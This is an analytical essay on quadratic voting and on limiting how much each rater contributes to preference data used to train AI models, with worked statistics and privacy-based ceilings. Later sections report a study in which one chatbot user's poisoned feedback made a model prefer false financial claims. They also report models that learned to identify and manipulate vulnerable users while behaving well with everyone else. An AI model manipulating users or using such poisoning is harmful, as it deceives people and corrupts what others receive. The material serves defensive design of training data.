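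The theorem also doesn't cover the version with credits. Casella and Sanchez (2018), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, noted that nobody had rigorous results for budgets spread over several decisions. A voter who thinks votes are equally likely to matter on every issue will still divide their votes in proportion to how much they value each issue. With 100 credits, a voter who values two issues at 3 and 4 will cast 6 and 8 votes, but so will someone who values them at 30 and 40. The credits show how much a person cares about one issue relative to another, but they don't allow the comparison between people that the proof relies on.

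The argument for quadratic voting also assumes that voters have different interests. It can fail if they all want the same thing but differ in what they know. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025) finds that quadratic voting can then do worse than selling votes at a constant price, because the rising price discourages well-informed people from using their information fully. A weight ceiling causes the same loss when it restrains an accurate forecaster. Quadratic voting is therefore a poor choice when the organiser wants the right answer to a question, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

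### Compared with a hard ceiling

A fixed budget of credits limits the number of votes anyone can cast on one issue to the square root of the budget. With 100 credits, a person can cast at most 10 votes on a single issue, or one vote on each of 100 issues.

If an organiser let everyone cast up to 10 free votes on each issue, anyone who wanted to win would cast all 10 every time. The ballots would show which side people were on but not how much they cared. Under quadratic voting, exaggerating on one issue uses up credits that the voter could spend on another, so differences in vote counts below the ceiling still indicate something about how much people care.

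Collecting that information also lets a single-minded voter have more influence on one issue. Suppose there are ten issues and most people spread 100 credits evenly, which gives them about 3.2 votes on each. Someone who spends all 100 credits on one issue gets 10 votes there, about 3.2 times as many as the others. If votes cost one credit each, that person would have 10 times as many votes on the issue as the others. With one vote per person on each issue, everyone would have the same number.

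Blockchain organisations often give votes to people who hold their tokens, and some set each holder's votes at the square root of their holding. Someone with 100 times as many tokens then gets 10 times as many votes. If one holder has 10,000 tokens and 99 others have 100 each, the large holder gets about 9% of the votes under this rule, compared with just over 50% if each token carried one vote.

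| | One token, one vote | Square root of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holder's share of votes | 50.3% | 9.2% |
| Effective number of contributors | 3.9 | 60 |
| Fewest holders with a majority | 1 | 46 |

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that the square root makes voting power more equal under certain conditions, as measured by the last measure in the table and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. However, the square root only slows the growth of influence. If the largest holder bought a million tokens, they would again have just over half the votes, whereas a ceiling of 10 percent would hold at any level of wealth. Both rules also work only if nobody splits their tokens among several accounts.

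Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor tops up private contributions so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor pays nothing. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) points out that the square root of the amount a project receives is the number of votes it would get if the contributions were voting credits. A version of the formula that discounts groups of linked donors can therefore also be used for voting.

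### Do the extra votes measure anything?

The theory assumes that people spend credits on what they care about. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested this on 3,551 US adults in October 2018. Respondents gave their opinions on ten policies, including gun control, abortion and a border wall, using one of three randomly assigned methods. The first was an ordinary scale from strong opposition to strong support. The second added a question about how important the issue was to them. The third was quadratic voting with 100 credits.

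Respondents then had chances to act on their opinions. They could pledge part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some could write to senators about abortion and minimum wage bills, or cut a payment to a stranger whose views they disliked. A good measure of intensity should separate people who act from those who don't.

On the ordinary scale, answers about gun control bunched at strong support, so people who donated fell in the same category as people who didn't. Quadratic voting separated these people, and those who cast more votes gave more. It predicted both kinds of donation significantly better than the ordinary scale did. Its advantage was less certain for the later tasks, which had about half as many participants. Adding the importance question gave no statistically significant improvement on any of the six outcomes.

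About 6 percent of the quadratic voting group dropped out, though, compared with 1 percent in the other groups, and everyone who used quadratic voting had to watch a 90-second video first. The experiment also didn't test whether decisions would improve, since the votes didn't decide anything.

Casella and Sanchez did look at decisions. In 2016 they surveyed about 600 Californians on four proposed ballot measures. They asked people to divide 100 points among the measures to show how much each one mattered to them. One group then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, with each vote on a different measure. The other group used "storable votes", in which each person has one ordinary vote per measure and one bonus vote to use on any measure.

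Neither system changed any result in the original samples, so the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers. They scored each voting rule by adding up the points belonging to the winning sides and expressing the sum as a percentage of the highest possible total. The figures below are averages over four assumptions about how people vote.

| | Quadratic voting | Quadratic voting plus ordinary votes | Storable votes |
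|---|---|---|---|
| Score under majority rule | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| Score under the new system | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Elections where a minority won at least one measure | 31% | 20.5% | 35% |
| Share of those elections that scored worse than majority rule | 32% | 19% | 11% |

The two groups are hard to compare because majority rule had left little room for improvement in the first. Casella and Sanchez adjusted the quadratic sample to match the other group's views on immigration, the most contested measure. With that adjustment, quadratic voting raised the score from 97 to 99.5 percent, and only 6 percent of elections with a minority win did worse than under majority rule. Quadratic voting's record therefore depends a good deal on whether a minority cares much more than the majority does. The scoring also favors quadratic voting, because giving everyone 100 points assumes that everyone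 has the same total amount at stake, just as an equal budget of credits does.

The middle column is probably the most useful to an organiser. Giving everyone one ordinary vote per measure, on top of their quadratic votes, removed many of the mistaken minority wins without lowering the average score.

Public bodies have used quadratic voting too. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used it to rank spending bills, and Taiwan has used it to choose projects in a government hackathon. These cases show that people can use the system, but showing that it chose better than another rule would require a second ballot under that rule.

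### Votes on how an AI model should behave

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. One grant went to Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss a question with a chatbot and with each other, then vote. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 177 participants. The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States.

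The question was how an image generator should respond to a prompt such as "A nurse helping a CEO", which tends to produce a female nurse and a male executive. Participants voted on whether to keep the current model, have it use additional information about the user, have it track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests. The researchers randomly assigned people to quadratic or ranked voting. They also split the tokens equally within some groups, while in others they gave 80 percent of the tokens to a fifth of the people.

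In the first round, people using quadratic voting put about 15 percent of their tokens on additional user information, compared with 27 percent under ranked voting, a statistically significant difference. Tracking preferences still had the highest average share in all four groups. The voting method made no significant difference in the second round. The split of tokens made no significant difference in either round, although one analysis of the second round came close (p = 0.08).

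Those averages count every participant equally, however many tokens they held, so they don't show how far the richest fifth moved the final tally. A rough estimate can start from the unequal split, which gives each favoured person 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. If everyone divides their tokens in the same way, the square root reduces that to four times as many votes, and the favoured fifth's share falls from 80 percent of the tokens to 50 percent of the votes. In a group of 100, the effective number of contributors rises from 31 to 64. Giving everyone the same number of tokens would raise it to 100.

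Participants rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than ranked voting, but slightly lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. They were more likely to feel that it gave them a meaningful voice when tokens were equal. The study made dozens of comparisons with fewer than 30 people in each group, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Sharma and colleagues warn that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their numbers justify. One participant doubted that developers would act on the result, a problem that no voting rule can fix.

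### Votes among AI models

*Inclusive.AI*, an earlier account of the project by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, notes that one advantage of simulating voters with language models is that the organiser can prevent them from trading votes, which is hard to do with people. The later *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) uses the square root to combine the judgments of several language models, which propose answers and then score one another's proposals. Each evaluator has 100 points, and the software scales its scores down if they add up to more. An answer that gets x points from an evaluator receives √x/10 votes, so 100 points give it one vote and 25 points give it half a vote.

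This limits the influence of one evaluator that strongly favors an answer, but the usual argument for quadratic voting doesn't apply. That argument assumes voters weigh each extra vote against a private benefit. The models' task is to find a correct answer, and a model that simply reports its scores makes no such comparison. Taking square roots can also reverse a sensible result. Suppose one evaluator gives all its points to answer A, while two others give B 36 points each and divide the rest among several other answers. A leads by 100 points to 72, but B wins by 1.2 votes to 1. If the first evaluator gave A all its points because it had checked the calculation, the rule has overridden the best evidence available.

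*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that vote alongside people in blockchain organisations. If agents know more than the other voters about a proposal's quality, the rising price of extra votes may discourage them from using that knowledge. Agents can also open accounts cheaply, which makes any per-account limit easier to evade.

### Objections and replies

Many people's first objection is that the system is too complicated. The higher dropout rate in the survey experiment supports this, as does Casella and Sanchez's decision to simplify the rule before testing it. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) warns that the theory assumes perfectly rational voters and could be counterproductive with real ones. Software can do the arithmetic. Wellings (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, tested displays showing how many tokens a voter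 has left, though only for cumulative voting, a related system in which every vote costs the same.

Confusion may also do less harm than expected. When Casella and Sanchez simulated voters who knew which side they were on but placed their votes at random, the average score was the same as under majority rule. That result wouldn't hold if one side understood the system better than the other. Trust is a harder problem, because a majority that loses to a minority has to accept a rule it may not understand.

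The second objection concerns wealth. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, the rich voter will buy ten times as many votes for the same strength of feeling. Those votes cost 100 times as much, so the square root softens the effect of wealth but doesn't remove it. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits does remove it. Georgescu and colleagues consider this the most practical version, and they argue that the results for money should carry over in large electorates, where each person would spend very little. But when two people both rank an issue first, equal credits can't show that it matters more to one of them.

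Budgets also tie unrelated issues together. Suppose the voter who cast 6 and 8 votes on issues worth 3 and 4 to them now faces a third issue, a noisy controversy worth 12. Their best use of 100 credits becomes about 2.3, 3.1 and 9.2 votes, which cuts their influence on the first two issues by more than 60 percent. If the controversy draws more votes away from one side than the other, whoever put it on the ballot may have changed the results on the first two issues. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* describes this as a way for special interests to win the decisions that only they are watching.

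*Quadratic Voting*, a page by RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, presents the trade-off as a virtue because people who use many votes on one issue have fewer left for others. That is a fair answer when the list of issues is neutral. If someone can add issues to draw votes away from other issues, the organiser could fix the list in advance or give each topic its own vote budget. Giving everyone an ordinary vote on every issue would also help, since added issues can't use those votes up.

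Quadratic voting is not strategyproof. Georgescu and colleagues prove that with three or more options, a voter can sometimes do better by giving another option more votes than their favourite. For example, if your favourite rule for a chatbot has no chance of winning, you would do better to spend your credits on the more acceptable of the two leading rules. The vote totals then partly reflect people's guesses about which rule will win. A developer who wants the totals to measure what the public values should hide the running totals until voting ends, although voters can still guess.

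## Limits on how much each rater adds to preference data

Quadratic voting charges more for each extra vote. Preference data usually creates the opposite incentive, because developers pay raters for every comparison and count each one equally in training. A rater's weight is then their share of the comparisons, which depends mainly on how many hours they work. Under a per-rater limit, extra hours stop adding weight once the rater reaches the limit. Whether this improves the trained model depends on how much raters differ and on whether the developer wants to learn about the average comparison or the average person.

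### How unevenly raters contribute

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless answers by asking crowdworkers to chat with a language model about anything they liked and choose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data, so the effective number of contributors was at most about 31, however many others took part.

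The researchers didn't treat this as a fault. They read the prolific workers' conversations, picked out people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, and kept working with them for the rest of the project. A cap on each worker's labels would have discarded data from the people they trusted most. Still, when Anthropic's staff judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

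Volunteers' contributions can be just as uneven. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that more than 13,500 people helped build, but a few "power users" supplied a significant share of it. The project had encouraged them with points, levels and leaderboards. When several volunteers ranked replies to the same message, the project merged their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, so each had one ballot on that message. But someone who ranked thousands of messages still influenced thousands of results, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents the most active users' values and interests.

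A project can also limit each rater's contribution when it collects the data. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked each of 1,500 participants for six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Some people did more or fewer, so the researchers also released a balanced subset. Six conversations are less than 0.1 percent of the 8,011 collected. The researchers also capped the influence of groups by setting country quotas outside the UK and the US, so that places with many active online workers wouldn't dominate. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a later study that uses PRISM, keeps at most one conversation per participant. That rule and the study's other filters reduced 7,125 conversations to 1,384.

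Large paid projects can fall in between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports on 3,603 annotators in five countries, who completed a median of 26 conversations each. The busiest annotator completed 249, almost ten times the median but at most about half a percent of all conversations.

Dividing the work evenly doesn't help much when there are very few raters. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a design project in which 18 participants with similar workloads made 42,235 comparisons of images. A limit on each person's share would have changed little, and the effective number of contributors could never have exceeded 18. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, relied on fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors. Human work accounted for only a couple of percent of the final training pool but produced most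 of the gains in performance, so the annotators' influence was much greater than their share of the labels.

Outsiders often can't check how much of a dataset comes from a few raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few public datasets have several raters per comparison and also keep each rater's labels. The popular dataset HelpSteer2 provides combined scores with no rater identities. PRISM keeps identities, but each conversation has only one participant, so nobody can compare two people's judgments of the same answers.

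### Dropping labels or reducing their weight

A developer who knows which rater gave which label can limit prolific raters' influence in two ways. The simpler way is to keep at most h labels from each person, chosen at random, and then train the reward model as usual.

The other way keeps every label but gives a prolific rater's labels less weight. If a rater gave n labels, each gets the weight

c = min(h, n) / n,

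and the developer fits the reward model by minimising

sum over all labels of c × (−log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice).

If each rater's total weight is limited to 200, a rater who gave 40 labels keeps a full weight of 1 on each. A rater who gave 4,000 gets a weight of 0.05 on each, for a total of 200. Keeping only 200 of that rater's labels at full weight would give the same total but use less of the data.

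Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, compared dropping data with reweighting it to estimate an average when the organiser also adds noise to protect users' privacy. With the best limit for each method, dropping data gives at most four times the variance of reweighting it, and they found cases where the ratio approaches 1.5. Their proofs assume that all users' data come from the same distribution, which describes people's opinions poorly.

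Dropping labels also causes problems for methods that compare a rater's labels with one another. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, presents a way to learn how strong each preference is, and one version groups comparisons by rater. This grouping works only if each rater supplied enough labels. A cap of one or two labels per person would rule it out, whereas keeping the labels and lowering their weights would leave the groups intact.

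### When a ceiling helps

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a cautious reply to a blunt one. Twenty raters give 4,000 labels each and 500 give 40 each. The busiest 20 supply 80 percent of the 100,000 labels, as in Anthropic's data. A cap of 200 labels per rater keeps 4,000 labels from the busiest 20 and all 20,000 from the others, so it discards 76 percent of the data.

Each rater has a true rate at which they prefer caution, and these rates vary from person to person with variance t. A single label is also partly random and adds a variance of 0.2. If the raters are a random sample of the population, then

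variance of the estimate = t / (effective number of raters) + 0.2 / (number of labels).

The ceiling raises the effective number from 31 to 360, which divides the first term by more than 11. It also cuts the number of labels from 100,000 to 24,000, which multiplies the second term by about four. The table shows typical errors in percentage points.

| Ceiling | Labels kept | Effective number of raters | Error if t = 0.04 | Error if t = 0 |
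|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 31 | 3.58 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 77 | 2.29 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 24,000 | 360 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 20,800 | 520 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

When t is 0.04, a typical rater's true rate is 20 points from the average. Nearly all the error then comes from having too few different people, and the ceiling of 200 cuts the variance to about one-eleventh. When t is zero, raters are interchangeable and only the number of labels matters, so the same ceiling raises the variance about fourfold. The two effects balance when t is about 0.0002, where raters' true rates typically differ from the average by only 1.5 points.

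An unneeded ceiling also adds little error in a dataset this large. It raises the typical error by 0.15 points if raters are all alike, while omitting it adds about 2.5 points if they differ a great deal. The case for a ceiling is weaker in small datasets. If everyone had given a tenth as many labels and the ceiling were 20, the typical error would be the same with or without it at a t of about 0.002, which corresponds to typical differences of nearly 5 points between raters.

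A rater's 4,000th label adds very little, because the first few hundred have already shown what that person thinks. The best weight for a rater with n labels is proportional to

n / (n + 0.2/t).

If t is 0.04, this is n/(n + 5), so a rater reaches half the maximum weight after five labels, and someone with 4,000 labels should get only about 12 percent more weight than someone with 40. If t is 0.0002, a rater needs 1,000 labels to reach half the maximum, and the rater with 4,000 labels should get about 21 times as much weight as the one with 40.

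Keeping all the labels and capping each rater's total weight instead hardly changes these results. With t at 0.04 and a limit of 200, the variance is only 1 percent lower than if the developer drops the extra labels. With t at zero, it is 16 percent lower. Most of the remaining random error comes from the 500 people with 40 labels each, and extra labels from the other 20 people can't reduce that part.

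The developer can estimate t from the spread of raters' own averages. Among people with 40 labels each, random variation alone gives those averages a variance of 0.2/40, or 0.005. Subtracting that from an observed variance of 0.045 gives a t of about 0.04. A t of 0.0002 would be hard to tell from zero with 500 raters, but the choice of ceiling hardly matters when t is that small. The estimate works only if raters judge similar material. Bai and colleagues let workers choose their own subjects, so two workers' averages could differ because one asked about recipes and the other about medicine.

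The ceiling also changes how far a hostile rater can move the estimate. A busy rater who reverses every label can move it by up to 4 points without the ceiling and up to 0.8 points with it. For a rater with 40 labels, the maximum rises from 0.04 to 0.17 points. A ceiling therefore gives more influence to small accounts, which are the easiest to create.

### The average label and the average person

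The calculation assumed that busy raters are a random sample of people, which may not be true. Suppose the 20 busy raters prefer the cautious reply 70 percent of the time and everyone else prefers it 50 percent of the time. The average over all labels is 66 percent. It falls to 53 percent with the ceiling of 200, and to 51 percent if every rater counts equally.

The right figure depends on its use. A developer who wants to predict the next label from the same workforce should use 66 percent. One who wants to know what people in general prefer should use a figure near 51 percent, if the 520 raters represent the public. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, which discusses database queries that protect privacy, similarly notes that the average of users' averages can differ greatly from the average of all values, although the differences in practical applications did not seem to introduce significant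 bias.

There is a reasonable case for using the average label when the raters are a product's own users, since people who use a chatbot more have more at stake in how it behaves. That argument fails for paid raters, whose label counts reflect how much time they had for the work. The remaining argument for giving heavy raters more weight is that they are more skilled, which matters only if the question has a right answer. On a matter of taste, even perfect consistency wouldn't help much. If t is 0.04 and the busy raters' labels had no random variation, the variance of the uncapped estimate would fall by less than 0.2 percent.

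Giving each rater equal weight still doesn't measure how strongly people feel. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that when raters differ, no method can reliably recover their average scores from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two raters. Suppose one answer wins 75 percent of the time. Both raters may score it 1.1 points higher than the other answer, or one may be indifferent while the other scores it 10 points higher and picks it almost every time. The pooled data look the same, but the average gap is 1.1 points in the first case and 5 in the second. A developer who keeps rater identities can tell the cases apart, because the two raters pick the winning answer equally often in the first case but not in the second.

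### Choosing the ceiling

The most developed methods for choosing a cap come from privacy research. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's data were included. There must be enough noise to hide the largest contribution any one person could make, so a few very active users can make the result much less accurate. Capping each person's contribution reduces the noise needed but discards any data above the cap.

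Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, start with the task of publishing a total. If user i contributes xᵢ items and the ceiling is T, the expected error is at most

T/ε + sum over users of max(0, xᵢ − T),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The first term is the noise, and the second is the bias from cutting off large contributions. Raising the ceiling by one item adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one item from each user who is still above it. The best ceiling therefore leaves about 1/ε users above it. If ε is 0.02, that is the 50th-largest contribution. It doesn't matter how far above the ceiling those users are.

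Researchers had often capped each person's contribution at the median. Amin and colleagues tested this using 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people and found that neither the median nor the 95th percentile worked well at every level of privacy.

A developer who adds no noise can use the same reasoning to weigh the harm from manipulation. Suppose they expect one hostile rater to submit as many labels as the ceiling T allows, and judge that each hostile label does as much harm as losing 50 honest ones. The total harm is then 50T plus the number of labels discarded, and the best ceiling is again the 50th-largest contribution, which is 40 labels in the example. If a hostile label did only as much harm as losing 10 honest ones, no ceiling would be worthwhile, because only 20 raters gave more than 40 labels and lowering the ceiling by one label would discard 20 honest labels to remove one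 hostile one.

When the goal is to train a model, Amin and colleagues divide the error into three parts: bias, sampling error from having less data, and privacy noise. The bias depends on how much the ceiling changes each user's share of the data and how much users differ. It is zero if users are alike or the ceiling removes nothing. In the rater example, the busy raters' share falls from 80 to 17 percent, so the average moves by 63 percent of any difference between them and the other raters. Amin and colleagues count this shift as error because they want to reproduce the original mix of data. A developer who cares about the average person would count most of it as a correction.

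They suggest using the fraction of data kept as a simple guide to the possible bias. In their simulations, the best limits restricted only two to eight users. They also found that if some users keep supplying a fixed fraction of the data as the dataset grows, no limit removes both the bias and the noise.

In *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*, Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2023) extend the method to counts in many categories, such as how often each topic appears. With d categories, setting the ceiling at the (d/ε)-th largest contribution gives at most twice the error of the best possible ceiling, even if users differ in what they contribute. The ceiling should be lower when there are more categories, because the organiser adds noise to each one. Their version scales down a prolific user's counts while keeping their proportions, much like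 reducing the weight of a rater's labels.

In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case error across all possible datasets. The rule they found keeps all the values but moves a prolific user's values towards the middle of the scale. If 0 and 1 stand for the two replies and the allowance is 200 labels, the rule would move every label from a rater with 4,000 labels to 0.475 or 0.525. It did better than Amin and colleagues' method in some of their experiments, but it suits preference data badly. If all 520 raters in the example preferred caution 70 percent of the time, the estimate would be about 55 percent.

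Contribution limits are now an ordinary step in preparing private data, and Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) cover them in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide for practitioners. The limits are harder to enforce than to choose, as Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) explain in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*. The organiser must keep a stable identifier with every record, and so must store more personal information than it otherwise would. An identifier such as a browser cookie also may not correspond to exactly one person.

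A record may also belong to several people. If one volunteer writes a prompt, another writes the reply and a third ranks it, the comparison could count towards all three limits. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for handling shared records. In each round, everyone still below their limit proposes the records they prefer, up to the number they have left, and the software accepts a record only if all its owners propose it. Nobody exceeds their limit, but once a person reaches it, the software can't accept any more of the records they share with others.

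### Feedback from a single user

Under the variance formula, a label's effect is proportional to its share of the data. That is reasonable for an average, but a language model can learn a specific claim from a few hundred examples. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) tested whether a chatbot user who can only write prompts and rate the answers could change the model's answers to everyone else. They mixed poisoned feedback with ordinary feedback, trained a small open model on the mixture, and had it choose between true and false statements about financial news.

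Without poisoned feedback, the model preferred the false statement about a third of the time. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned items, the rate rose to roughly 75 to 87 percent, while the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. With 1,000 poisoned items, increasing the number of clean items from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered the rate only from 85 to 73 percent.

The poisoned share fell from 33 percent to 9 percent between those two tests. Compared with training on the same clean data alone, the attack raised the rate by 58 percentage points in the first test and 41 in the second. If the effect had been proportional to the poisoned share, the second increase would have been about 16 points. The comparison is rough, because a rate of 85 percent leaves little room to rise further. The 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect persists under two common training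 methods.

Limiting the number of items each user can submit may matter more than limiting each user's share of the feedback. If no user may supply more than 1 percent, one person can submit 100 items to a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 items to a dataset of a million. The share limit allows more items as the dataset grows, even though the number an attacker needs may hardly change. With a limit of 50 items per user, an attacker who needed 250 would have to control five accounts, whatever the size of the dataset.

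The experiment doesn't show that 50 is safe, though. Hilel and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as they added items, starting from as few as 10, and they identified no safe number. Nor does the experiment show that dilution fails at a commercial scale, since 10,000 clean items is a small dataset and the effect did shrink somewhat. The clean items came from a dataset that the model had already trained on, and they covered unrelated subjects, whereas real users might discuss the same news and mark the false answers down. The model had only 7 billion parameters and was prone to errors before the attack.

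### How to test a per-rater limit

None of these studies compares models trained on the same preference data with and without a per-rater ceiling. The evidence for ceilings is therefore indirect: a few raters supply much of the data in some datasets, using more raters is statistically better when people differ, and a few hundred items from one user can change a small model.

The choice of test data could easily decide the result of such an experiment. Developers often test a reward model on a random sample of labels held out of training. In the example, 80 percent of those labels would come from the same 20 busy raters, so a model that had learned their tastes would look more accurate. A fair test would hold out every label from some raters and give each of those raters equal weight in the score. It would also compare the ceiling with randomly deleting the same number of labels, to separate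 the effect of spreading influence from the effect of having less data.

The researchers could test robustness by adding poisoned feedback from one account and measuring how much each cap reduces the damage. They could also compare a cap with taking the median of each rater's average, which limits the influence of extreme raters as well as prolific ones.

### When one rater covers a whole topic

A rater with a small share of the whole dataset may supply nearly all the labels on one subject. Suppose a pharmacist gives 1,000 of the 1,020 labels on drug interactions, in a dataset of 100,000. The pharmacist's share is 1 percent overall and 98 percent on that subject, so a 2 percent limit on overall shares would not reduce the pharmacist's influence.

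A ceiling of 200 labels makes the data worse. It removes 78 percent of the labels on drug interactions and more than doubles the random error in the pharmacist's average. The model still depends on one person's opinion, because the pharmacist supplies 200 of the remaining 220 labels, or 91 percent. Hiring a second pharmacist would help more than any limit. Until then, the developer could exempt subjects that have only one or two raters and have somebody check those labels.

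Epasto and colleagues give a mathematical version of this problem, in which the data are used to estimate two separate quantities. One is best estimated with a high ceiling and the other with a low one, but dropping labels above a single ceiling applies the same limit to both. A method that weights each data point by what it adds can do better by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the data.

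Small groups of users can also have a large effect on how a model treats them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to manipulative answers. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A cap on each person's share of the data would hardly have changed this, because vulnerable users supplied all the feedback on conversations with people like them.

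### Influence through prompts and answers

Raters also affect a reward model by choosing what to compare. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so the 20 most active workers chose most of the topics and made most of the judgments. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. The earlier leaderboard test with Hungarian prompts showed how much the choice of questions can matter even if every vote is sincere.

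Procaccia and colleagues studied a related problem, datasets that contain near-copies of the same answer, which they call approximate clones. If each pair of answers appears equally often, the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Adding a near-copy of a weak answer therefore helps whichever answer beats it most easily.

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer C to answer A, 75 percent prefer C to B, and 90 percent prefer A to B. C wins 67.5 percent of its comparisons on average and A wins 65 percent, so C comes first. Now somebody adds a slightly reworded copy of B, and raters treat it just like B. A's average rises to 73 percent and C's to 70 percent, so A comes first. No rater has changed their mind, and the ranking could change this way even if every rater gave the same number of labels.

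Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers that are similar to others. If B and its copy each count half, the averages return to 65 and 67.5 percent and C leads again. They prove that, if the data reflect the true win rates, a copy's effect on the weighted scores shrinks toward zero as the copy gets closer to the original. In a test with AI-generated answers to one prompt and AI models as raters, copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

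Similarity weighting depends on a measure of how alike two texts are, and software may score two answers as similar when they differ by a single "not" and mean opposite things. The method also gives unusual answers more weight, so a developer would need to filter out spam first. Rater limits address a different problem, and a developer could use both. Limiting the number of prompts each person may write would also help, because it restricts how far one rater can decide what everyone else compares.

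## Medians and other rules that bound each rater's pull

Capping the number of labels per rater stops one rater from outweighing the others by working longer hours, but it doesn't limit how far the remaining labels can shift the model. A developer who knows which rater gave which label can instead fit a separate set of preferences for each rater, then combine the fits with a rule that limits how far any one of them can move the result. Simply averaging the fits would reward raters who exaggerate.

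### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. A follow-up project proposed turning each person's answers into a list of weights on features of the crash, then averaging the lists into one set for the car. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out the effects of this averaging when people disagree.

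The model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group agrees. Each list of weights is a vector of length one, so only its direction matters and nobody can gain by reporting bigger numbers. When the two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas. The average points between the two vectors, and the closer it is to the minority's, the more disputed cases the minority wins.

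A minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of disputed cases if the arrows are 90 degrees apart, but only about 13 percent if they are 150 degrees apart. At 150 degrees, it can raise its share to about 17 percent by reporting a more extreme direction than it believes in. But the majority can exaggerate in the other direction, and it is always large enough to return the average to exactly the direction it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the two groups' reports reach an equilibrium. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, the reports never reach one. Group members don't need to coordinate, because each person only needs to know the average direction and the size of the groups.

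Taking the median of ratings on a single scale removes the reward for exaggerating. Suppose five raters want a chatbot's caution set at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. The median is 5, and the rater who wants 7 can't raise it by reporting 10. Reporting less than 5 would lower it. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that raters can't do better than reporting honestly if they like a result less the further it lies from their favourite.

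With several features, the developer can take the median of each weight separately. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof in the Moral Machine model, but the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which uses the weights of one person picked at random, is also strategyproof and gives the minority its way 30 percent of the time. But it ignores everyone else, which is hard to defend for a decision about who survives a crash.

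### What one strategic rater can do to RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to language models. In its setting, each of k raters labels n fixed comparisons. An answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of d features, and the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater may label as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across raters.

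Suppose answer A scores 0.5 on each of two features, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. A is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1. B is worth 0.75 to the first rater and 0 to the second, so A wins. If the first rater instead labels as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The winning answer is then worth 0.75 to the first rater instead of 0.5.

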